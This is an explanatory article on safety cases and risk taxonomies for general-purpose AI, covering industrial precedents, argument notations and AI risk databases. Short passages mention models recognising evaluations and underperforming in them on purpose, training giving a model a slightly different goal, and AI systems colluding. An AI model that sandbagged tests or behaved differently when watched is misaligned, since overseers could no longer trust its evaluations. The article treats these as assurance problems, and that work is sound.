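# Safety cases and risk taxonomies for general-purpose AI

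## What safety cases, risk taxonomies and risk models are

A safety case is a written argument that uses evidence to show, step by step, why a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, in some industries as a condition of their licence. Since about 2024, researchers, developers and governments have been trying to apply the method to general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many tasks and that other firms can build into many products.

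A safety case draws on two other tools, risk taxonomies and risk models. A risk taxonomy sorts the harms an AI model might cause, or the causes of those harms, into categories. A risk model describes how one harm could come about, in enough detail for someone to estimate its probability and severity.

### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", two words that people often use interchangeably in everyday English. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Electropedia's *hazard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, includes electric shock, crushing and drowning among its examples. A risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An uncovered well is a drowning hazard even if nobody goes near it, but the size of the risk depends on how many children play nearby and how deep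 the water is.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique of AI safety cases, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York add another term from the same family of standards, "hazardous event". This is an event that can cause harm, here a child falling in. They note that it corresponds roughly to what AI researchers call a threat model.

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard altogether, for example by filling in a well. Where that is impossible, they reduce the probability of the harm, its severity, or both. The risk that remains after the safeguards is called the residual risk, and a named person or body, the risk owner, has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. A nuclear plant always carries some chance of a radiological spill, as Feakins and colleagues observe, because it runs on radioactive material. AI developers often can't remove the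 hazard either. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and add a filter on the model's outputs, but a few requests will get past both, and these make up the residual risk.

### One risk, from category to safety case

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at writing and debugging code. One risk is that someone with no particular skill uses the model to break into a hospital's network, locks the patient records and demands a ransom.

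The developer first needs to categorise this harm. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's taxonomy, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has four categories that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The hospital attack belongs under cyber offence, which covers attacks on critical infrastructure and anything that significantly lowers the barriers for would-be attackers. The Code separately lists causes, such as a model's ability to operate autonomously, its access to tools and its number of users.

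"Cyber offence" is too broad to estimate, so the next step is to describe a risk scenario, a chain of events from the model's capability to the harm. In this one, the attacker asks the model which of the hospital's machines are likely to run outdated software. The model helps him get into one machine and then move from it to the server that holds the records. He encrypts the records, the hospital turns ambulances away, and patients are harmed by late treatment. A scenario must also specify the attacker, because an experienced criminal gang could carry out the same attack with the tools it already has, and the model would add little. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other tools available.

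Developers use a risk model to estimate the risk a scenario poses. For each step, they estimate how likely an attacker who has completed the earlier steps is to succeed, both with and without the AI model. They condition on the earlier steps because an AI model that can guide an attacker through the first break-in can probably guide him through the second, so treating the steps as independent would underestimate his chance of completing them all. They also estimate how many people would try and how much harm would follow if one of them succeeded. The European Commission accepts estimates in the form of a verbal score such as "moderate", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, or ranges of probability and of damage in euros.

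An acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a risk is tolerable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example: a risk is unacceptable if the model has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The hospital attack would pass this test at almost any probability, because a ransom attack on one hospital is very unlikely to kill that many people. A developer that wants to control this risk needs a different criterion, such as a limit on the expected number of extra break-ins per year. It could also use a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said that further safeguards are needed. For instance, the threshold could be that an untrained person with the model can get into a realistic copy of a hospital network within a week. A capability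 is easier to measure than the number of future crimes, but it is a less direct measure of harm. The Code requires measurable tiers based on capabilities for its four fixed categories, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment.

The safety case comes last and argues that the limit is met. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an introduction from the British government's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list its three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. For the hospital, they might be these.

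- **Claim:** if the developer offers the model only through its own monitored service, untrained users will not reach the capability threshold for attacks on hospital networks.
- **Evidence:** in a trial, untrained volunteers with the model failed to get into a replica network, and a hired team of experts could not get the model past its refusals often enough to matter.
- **Argument:** the replica was at least as easy to enter as a real hospital, the volunteers were as motivated as real attackers and had as much time, and the monitoring would catch the persistent ones.

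The argument carries most of the weight, and a reader can attack each part of it. Perhaps the volunteers gave up after two days and a criminal would not. A specific reason of this kind why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be false is called a defeater. Authors are tempted to leave the argument out and let the test results speak. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, a proposal for cases about cyber risk, breaks its main claim into ever more specific sub-claims and attaches evidence to each; Feakins and colleagues object that one of these, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. (Engineers often draw the whole structure as a diagram.)

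### Why the order matters

The European Commission prescribes the same sequence: identify the risks, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable, and if it is not, add safeguards and start again from identification. Each later step covers only the risks already identified. If the developer's taxonomy had contained no category for cyber offence, nobody would have written the hospital scenario or estimated its risk, and the safety case could have left it out without containing any faulty reasoning. Such an omission is harder for reviewers to catch than a weak inference, because they can find it only by comparing the safety case with their own list of harms.

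A safety case can leave out harms by definition as well as by oversight. Feakins and colleagues report that an influential 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes, which it defines as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". The hospital attack would probably fall below that threshold. Feakins and colleagues also discuss a well-established hazard, in which training gives a model a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. They ask whether this counts only once the foreseeable damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. A high threshold is reasonable in that an analysis of every harm would never finish and the largest harms deserve the most care. But the choice of threshold determines much of the conclusion before anybody has run a test, so a safety case should defend its list of harms as well as its treatment of them.

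To limit the damage, the Code requires signatories to go beyond its four fixed categories and compile their own list from broader types of risk, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. They must also take into account serious incidents and near misses involving their own and similar models. An attack that nobody foresaw can therefore enter the taxonomy after it has happened once.

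### Safety cases, system cards and safety frameworks

Developers of general-purpose models already publish system cards and safety frameworks, which readers can easily mistake for safety cases. A system card describes the tests that the developer ran on a particular model, the results and the safeguards. A safety framework is a company policy that states which severe risks the developer tracks, how it will measure them and what it will do at each capability threshold. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a sample framework for a hypothetical developer. Its sections cover how the company identifies, analyses and accepts risks in general.

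For the hospital risk, a system card might report what share of a set of hacking exercises the model solved, but readers largely have to judge for themselves whether that share is worrying. A safety case has to argue from such results to a conclusion about whether the system is safe. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The distinction is blurred in practice because, as they note, system cards arguably already contain a rough argument of one type, that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to do serious harm.

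The framework applies to all of a company's models, while a safety case applies to one. A case may start from the framework and argue that the model stays below every threshold in it. Buhl and colleagues insist that this is not enough, because the case must also explain why staying below the thresholds means the risk is acceptable. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended corporate network unaided. A developer whose model cannot do this has kept to its policy. But a much less capable model might still be able to break into a hospital with old, unpatched machines, and a safety case would have to address that risk.

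### Who reads a safety case

Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute describe a process in which a writer sends the safety case to a red team, whose job is to find flaws in the argument. The red team either returns the case with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. In a company, the decision-makers are senior managers or the board, and they usually decide whether to release the model. They are rarely specialists in hospital networks or AI testing, which is one reason to write out the reasoning. Engineers also consult the case later. For example, if a technique for defeating the model's refusals appears on social media, the team that responds can check whether the case assumed that such a technique would not work.

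The red team may be inside or outside the company. An outside reviewer has less stake in the answer but depends on the developer for access to the model and the evidence. Regulators can be both reviewer and decision-maker. In nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals, according to Buhl and colleagues, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. Under the EU Code, developers send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case in substance, though the Code does not use the term.

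The public gets the least from safety cases, which can be long and technical. The details that would convince a sceptic about the hospital risk, such as the exact point at which the model could no longer help, would also be useful to an attacker. The European Commission asks for published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and lets developers remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

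### Why general-purpose models are difficult

Engineers can work through a chemical plant's inventory of substances and its known purpose, but a general-purpose model has neither. People use it for whatever they can think of, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. The hospital attacker may never ask for anything that looks like an attack. He can have the model fix a script, translate a manual and polish an email, each of which thousands of honest users do every day. So the taxonomy is bound to be incomplete, and the scenarios are a sample from a much larger set. A developer could argue only that the model is safe for one application, but would have to give up the general release that makes such models valuable.

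Developers also learn what a model can do mostly by testing it after training, because they don't design in abilities such as finding flaws in hospital software the way an engineer designs a valve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, drawing on more than 100 experts. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, it calls new capabilities difficult to predict "even for developers" and adds that benchmark results alone are not a reliable guide to real-world risk. Abilities also change after release, because users find better prompts, connect the model to new tools or train it further. A risk model based on last month's test scores can therefore be out of date even if the AI model's weights haven't changed. The safety case sketch in Buhl and colleagues allows for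 this by assuming a year's worth of improvement in prompting and tools, and it requires a new case when that buffer is used up.

The third difficulty is that some models can recognise when they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently from how they do in ordinary use. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research institute's summary of the Report, lists this among the critical findings because it makes testing less reliable. The EU Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming in it. If the model in the hospital example did this, the volunteers' failure to break into the replica network would be evidence of how the model behaves in trials, but very weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

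Aircraft do not raise this problem, and it would matter less if they did. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as the one for bird strikes are only one part of the argument. Nobody understands the inner workings of a general-purpose model that well, so arguments for its safety have so far relied much more on tests. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute recommend safety cases to developers, but acknowledge in the same text that, at the time of writing, nobody knew how to write robust arguments that the most advanced AI systems are safe. Their open questions include how far anyone can rely on capability tests and whether future models might deliberately underperform in them.

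## How industry used safety cases before general-purpose AI, 1965 to 2023

In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and spread radioactive material over the surrounding farmland. Britain's nuclear industry responded by adopting safety cases in 1965, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). The railways followed after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988, and the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha explosion, also in 1988. The most recent addition is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

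### From rules to goals

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, the day shift took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He recommended that the operator of every offshore installation be required to submit a safety case, and that the government move offshore regulation from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put the first recommendation into law. An operator could no longer run a platform unless the Executive had accepted its safety case.

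This changed what inspectors did. Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator writes detailed rules, such as how many lifeboats a platform needs, and inspectors check whether the operator has followed them. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets the goal, and the operator chooses the means and has to show that they are good enough. The reasoning, according to Habli and colleagues, is that the people who build and run a system know best how to make it safe, and that written rules fall behind the technology in a fast-moving industry. Rushby (2015) adds in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that rules mostly record the lessons of past accidents, so they do little to cover new ways for a system to fail. The disadvantage is that inspectors need more expertise and confidence to reject an operator's argument than to count lifeboats.

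The goal in British law is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 obliges employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation treats the two phrases as equivalent and expects every nuclear safety case to show that the operator has met the standard. In a 1949 case about the death of a coal miner, the courts had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

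Suppose a new gas detector would cut the annual chance of a fatal fire from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the platform has 20 years left, and such a fire would kill one person. On average, the detector would prevent 0.018 deaths (0.0009 × 20). If the operator values a prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £36,000. A detector that costs £50,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably still have to install it, because the cost is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If the detector cost £5 million, the operator could refuse. The law sets no exact ratio, so many cases between these two are open to argument.

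Meeting a numerical risk target is therefore not enough, because a cheap further improvement might still be available. The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists the belief that meeting the target is enough among the common mistakes it finds in safety cases. Another is adding the ALARP argument after the engineers have settled on a design. The regulator wants operators to develop the case alongside the plant. At the design stage, the case consists mostly of intentions and claims, but by the time the plant operates it needs much more evidence and analysis.

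### Two notations for the argument

A safety case for a large plant can run to many volumes, and the reasoning isn't always easy to find. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes cases whose authors left assumptions implicit and treated the context as common knowledge. Two notations came into wide use as a remedy. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and Adelard, a British consultancy, developed Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE).

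The York researchers first tried to apply philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how people argue in practice directly to industrial safety cases. According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study for a British assessment of university research, the companies involved needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail. The researchers therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with a software engineering method for breaking large goals into smaller ones. Adelard describes the result as a structure in which authors divide goals until they can support each sub-goal directly with evidence.

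Here is a small invented argument in GSN about a hospital pump that feeds morphine into a patient's vein.

- **Goal 1:** the pump will not give a patient on a general adult ward a dangerous overdose.
- **Context:** trained nurses set the rate, and the pharmacy supplies the morphine at one standard strength.
- **Strategy:** deal with each cause of an overdose separately.
- **Assumption:** there are only two causes. Either a nurse enters too high a rate, or the motor runs faster than the rate she entered.
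- **Justification:** the pump has a separate safeguard against each cause, so engineers can test them one at a time.
- **Goal 2:** the pump rejects any rate above the ward's limit.
- **Solution 1, supporting Goal 2:** a report of a test in which the pump rejected all 500 excessive rates that testers entered.
- **Goal 3:** the pump stops within a second if the motor runs too fast.
- **Solution 2, supporting Goal 3:** a report of a test in which engineers forced the motor to run too fast 200 times and the pump stopped in time on every occasion.

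"Solution" is the GSN term for evidence. In a diagram, goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and solutions are circles. Arrows run from each goal down to its support.

In CAE, the same case might read as follows.

- **Claim:** the pump will not give a patient on a general adult ward a dangerous overdose.
- **Argument for the claim:** the pump controls the flow, so too much morphine can reach the vein only if the nurse sets too high a rate or the motor exceeds the rate she set. Engineers checked this list against ten years of incident reports on similar pumps and found no other cause.
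- **Sub-claim 1:** the pump rejects any rate above the ward's limit.
- **Argument for sub-claim 1:** the test covered the slips that nurses make most often, such as leaving out a decimal point, on pumps with the same software as those on the ward.
- **Evidence for sub-claim 1:** the report on the 500 excessive rates.
- **Sub-claim 2:** the pump stops within a second if the motor runs too fast.
- **Argument for sub-claim 2:** the test used the same motor and sensor as the finished pump, at every speed the motor can reach.
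- **Evidence for sub-claim 2:** the report on the 200 forced failures.

The diagrams differ mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis, with GSN users concentrating on the structure of the whole argument and CAE users on the justification for each step. In the pump example, the GSN version is quicker to read but leaves the reader to work out why 500 rejected rates are enough.

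Rushby's main complaint about both notations is that they lack precise rules for what their elements mean, including how an assumption affects the claims around it. When several teams write parts of a large case, one team may therefore rely on another's claim without noticing the conditions attached to it. Diagrams also don't suit every reader, and Holloway, a NASA researcher, has proposed five ways of setting out the same structure as text.

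### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Helmand province in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, led the independent investigation and published his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He summarised his findings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. This danger had been in the design for decades, and the air force had become used to fuel leaks.

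BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the Nimrod's safety case with a project team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's figures for the work, which took nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. Yet BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, a fire around the hot pipe, had both labels.

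The safety case listed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, but nobody had assessed it properly. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He found that none of the aircrew or engineers at the Nimrod's home base, who might have challenged this assumption, had helped to write the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. He concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have saved XV230.

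He found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced enormous documents, partly to justify their fees. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. Some GSN diagrams were yards long, and he warned that such complexity gives people false comfort. Lord Cullen had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector complained that auditors chased "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

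Haddon-Cave still thought the method invaluable and recommended that the Ministry keep it. He wanted shorter documents, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and a new name, "Risk Cases", to remind authors to manage risk rather than assume safety. In a statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009), he noted that the Ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name did not last; Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

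### Leveson's objection, and the replies

Better management might have saved the Nimrod safety case, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has the more basic objection that writing a safety case itself encourages bad reasoning. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) reserves the term "safety case" for an argument that a system is safe. Engineers who set out to write one are prone to confirmation bias, because they look for evidence that supports their conclusion and interpret ambiguous results in its favour. An engineer who asks how the system could kill somebody will look in different places. Leveson also worries that regulators may adopt the engineers' way of thinking when they should act as adversaries.

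Some practitioners doubt that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft would not have the same bias. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that submitted the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic difference. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements, and both groups could be biased. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) is less favourable to Leveson's critics. It reports research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York, consider the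 bias one of the credible objections, although they reject the claim that engineers always write safety cases at the end of development.

The most direct remedy is to make somebody search for defeaters, the reasons why the argument might fail. A defeater can attack the safety case for the morphine pump in three places:

- **The claim:** a hospital reports that a patient received an overdose from this model of pump.
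- **The evidence:** the testers used an older version of the software.
- **The step from evidence to claim:** all 500 test rates were above the ward's limit, but a nurse who types 4 instead of 2 may stay below the limit and still give a frail patient too much.

The assumption that an overdose has only two causes also has a defeater. If the tubing comes loose from the pump, morphine can run into the vein under gravity, even with the motor switched off. The authors then have to show that this cannot happen, add a safeguard such as a clamp that closes automatically, or weaken the claim. In each case they have had to look for ways the pump could cause harm, which is what Leveson wants. The third version of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) added a way to draw such counter-arguments in the diagram, so later readers can see which objections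 the authors answered.

People who write a safety case may not search hard for objections to it, so a second reply is independent review. Tim Kelly, a York researcher whose list of "traps" Haddon-Cave recommended, warned that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells inspectors to leave the burden of proof with the operator. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, and XV230 kept flying with hazard H73 unresolved. A reviewer needs time to examine the engineering and authority to stop the project, and an adviser may have neither.

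As parts wear out and operators find shortcuts, a safety argument that was sound at the start gradually stops describing the real system. Nuclear licences therefore require periodic reviews of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence, in *System Safety Risk Management* (2019), wants reviewers to question even the methods that engineers originally used to identify hazards. A structured argument makes reviews easier, because an engineer who replaces a pump's motor can trace which claims relied on tests of the old one. But it helps only if people consult it, and the full safety case for the Nimrod was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

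### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

The evidence that safety cases work is weak. Habli and colleagues support the method, but acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that it is effective as a form of regulation. They write that industries adopt safety cases because the idea looks sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that it works. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found that little was known about what safety experts think of the benefits and difficulties of safety cases.

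Good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents would be hard to get. Major accidents are rare, so a platform might go 30 years without one whether or not its safety case is any good. The 1992 regulations applied to the whole offshore industry, which left no comparable group of British platforms without safety cases. They also came with a new regulator and other reforms from Lord Cullen's inquiry, so even a clear fall in accidents afterwards would not show which change had caused it.

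Developers of airliner software mostly follow DO-178C, a guideline that sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not state the argument that connects them to safety. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, although some incidents did come from faulty requirements. An industry can evidently achieve a good safety record without explicit safety cases, at least if it has decades of experience with similar products. Rushby still favours explicit arguments for new kinds of system, where that experience is a poorer guide.

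The Nimrod crash is the best-documented example on the other side. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have prevented it, which suggests that the method can save lives. But he also found that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. Both are judgements by a careful investigator working backwards from a single crash. They make it plausible that the quality of a safety case matters a great deal, but they can't show how often safety cases prevent accidents or how often bad ones help to cause them. On balance, the argument for safety cases rests on the reasoning behind them, and I would not put much weight on how many industries use them.

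### The first guidance for machine learning

Machine learning created a new problem for safety cases. Engineers can usually trace a requirement for conventional software to the code that implements it, but nobody writes the rules a trained model uses to recognise a pedestrian. In 2021 researchers at York published guidance called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which has six stages and supplies a GSN pattern for the argument at each.

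For a model that detects pedestrians in a self-driving car, the developers might first define the model's job and the setting in which the car will drive. Second, they turn the hazard, hitting somebody, into a requirement on the model, such as the distance at which it must detect a pedestrian and how often it may miss one. Third, they justify the data. If the car will drive at night and in rain, the training and test images must include enough people in those conditions. Fourth, they train the model and explain their choices. Fifth, they test it on images not used in training. Finally, they put it in the car and check that it still meets the requirement with the real cameras and that the rest of the car can cope with its errors.

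The fixed function makes almost every stage easier. Each test image either contains a pedestrian or doesn't, so the developers can count mistakes. They know roughly what a mistake would lead to, because they know the car's speed and braking distance. Because the setting is defined, they can compare the test data with it, and they have a reason to stop the car from driving in conditions the tests did not cover.

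In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A careful safety case could have exposed this gap, because reviewers could have compared the software's assumptions with how people behave on roads.

A general-purpose model has no fixed function or defined setting, and the same wrong answer could be harmless in one customer's product and fatal in another's. Habli and colleagues recommend AMLAS for models with a specific purpose and a separate argument about capabilities and safeguards for general-purpose ones. They also recommend a safety case for each wider system that contains the model. Safety engineers have since criticised developers for leaving out much of that wider argument, though a developer that releases a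 model to the public cannot know every system its customers will build.

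## Risk taxonomies built from research and policy documents, 2021 to 2026

Developers deciding which harms to consider can start with what others have already written. Since 2021, several teams have collected harms described in research papers, company policies and laws and sorted them into taxonomies, which range from a dozen categories to more than 300.

### How a team makes a taxonomy

The choice of sources determines much of what a taxonomy contains. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest project so far, a database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland and last updated in March 2026. The team excluded documents that were not in English or that covered only one industry or one kind of risk. The database therefore leaves out specialist work on AI and bioweapons, for example, and covers bioweapons only to the extent that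 general surveys of AI risk mention them.

The search found 17,288 records. Two reviewers used software that learned from their decisions and showed the records most likely to be relevant first, so that they could stop once the useful ones ran out. They checked whether the software would bring up four key papers and found that it had placed one of them several thousand records further down. When they switched to a different learning model, that paper appeared within the first two records. The reviewers screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Recommendations from experts and the public have since raised the total to 74.

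The team then extracted every category and subcategory of risk word for word, so "Privacy risks" could be one entry and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" another. A document that divides a topic into many subcategories adds more entries than one that covers it in a single paragraph.

Coding means assigning each entry to a category, and merging means deciding which categories to have. Slattery and colleagues did both together. They coded a sample of entries with an existing taxonomy, changed the categories where entries did not fit, and repeated the process. Coders should group descriptions of the same harm even when the wording differs, and separate different harms that share a word. For example, "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to a government watching people.

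The last step is to test whether two people, working separately, classify the same entries in the same way. The percentage of entries they agree on can overstate their consistency, because coders sometimes agree by chance. In the MIT database, 62% of the coded risks arise after a model's deployment, 13% before it, and 25% fall under "other". Two coders who assigned these labels at random in the same proportions would agree on about 46% of entries (0.62² + 0.13² + 0.25²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If real coders agreed on 80% of entries, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.46) ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.63.

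Nobody has published a figure for how often coders agree on the MIT categories. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed some cases with the team. The reviewers did check their agreement at an earlier stage, when deciding which documents to keep, and agreed on 21 of 23 sample records. That was an easy test because only about 1% of the screened records reached a full reading. Two reviewers who rejected almost everything would probably have agreed on nearly all 23. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked whether outsiders can use their categories reliably, and that a second coder for every entry would have reduced the risk of error.

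### One attack, sorted five ways

The category for the earlier example of an unskilled criminal who uses a coding model to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom depends on what the taxonomy sorts by.

A taxonomy that sorts risks by type of harm groups a cyberattack with malware and attacks on power grids, and a developer could hand the whole group to its security specialists. One that sorts by cause groups the same attack with other deliberate acts, such as making fake pornographic videos for blackmail. Cyberattacks and fake videos have little in common technically, but the developer might deal with both by training the model to refuse and by closing accounts.

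A taxonomy of actors would file the attack under criminals and a hostile state's attack on the same hospital under another category. The distinction helps in estimating uplift, because the state already has skilled hackers. A taxonomy of development stages would place the attack after release, although one could argue that the developer created the risk during training, when the model learned to find flaws in software. A taxonomy of victims would file the attack under harm to patients, together with a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, even though the chatbot case involves no attacker and needs a completely different remedy.

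A health regulator might reasonably prefer the last arrangement, and a developer's safety team the second. Most published lists use more than one principle, which makes their categories harder to count or compare.

### The main taxonomies

Later authors have borrowed more from DeepMind's list of risks than from any other. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, drew on computer science, linguistics and the social sciences. The 2022 version has six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Some areas overlap because "malicious uses" describes a motive while "misinformation" describes a kind of output, so a propagandist's fake news story fits both. The first two versions did not cover systems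 that pursue goals of their own, but a related list the group published in 2023 did.

NIST, the American government's standards agency, identified the risks in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) through a public working group and public comments. The profile is a companion to the agency's earlier, more general framework for managing AI risks. The final text has 12 risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it, according to *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. One is access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST concedes that much of this information is already public, but thinks that language models could help people without scientific training to analyse it. Another is "confabulation", which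 most people call hallucination. BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*, a news report on the draft, also lists data privacy, environmental concerns, information security and intellectual property.

Zeng and colleagues built the taxonomy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) by manually extracting categories from 8 government frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of 9 AI companies. The taxonomy has 4 top-level categories (system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights risks), which divide into 16, then 45, and finally 314 specific types. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses these detailed categories as the basis for a set of safety tests, and readers can use them to compare a company's policy with a government's rules item by item. However, the taxonomy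 includes only harms that a government or company had already written a rule about.

The MIT repository appeared the same year. According to AI CERTs, a training company, it contained 777 risks at launch and 1,612 in April 2025. The March 2026 version has 1,725. Slattery and colleagues found that some documents explained how risks arise while others listed the resulting harms, and that no single scheme could cover both, so they built two schemes.

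Their causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk:

- **Entity:** did a human or an AI system cause it?
- **Intent:** was it an expected result of pursuing some goal, or an unexpected one?
- **Timing:** did it arise before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. The original documents attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. The most common combination, at 18%, is a person deliberately causing harm with a deployed model, as in the hospital attack. Slattery and colleagues admit that the scheme is a simplification, because many risks come from interactions between people and AI systems, and because developers now retrain and update models already in use.

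The domain taxonomy started from Weidinger's six areas. The coders kept meeting risks that did not fit, mainly failures of AI systems, security flaws in them, and competition among developers. The result is seven domains:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

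These split into 24 subdomains, one more than in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). The added subdomain is multi-agent risks, in which AI systems that may each be safe on their own cause harm by colliding, competing or colluding.

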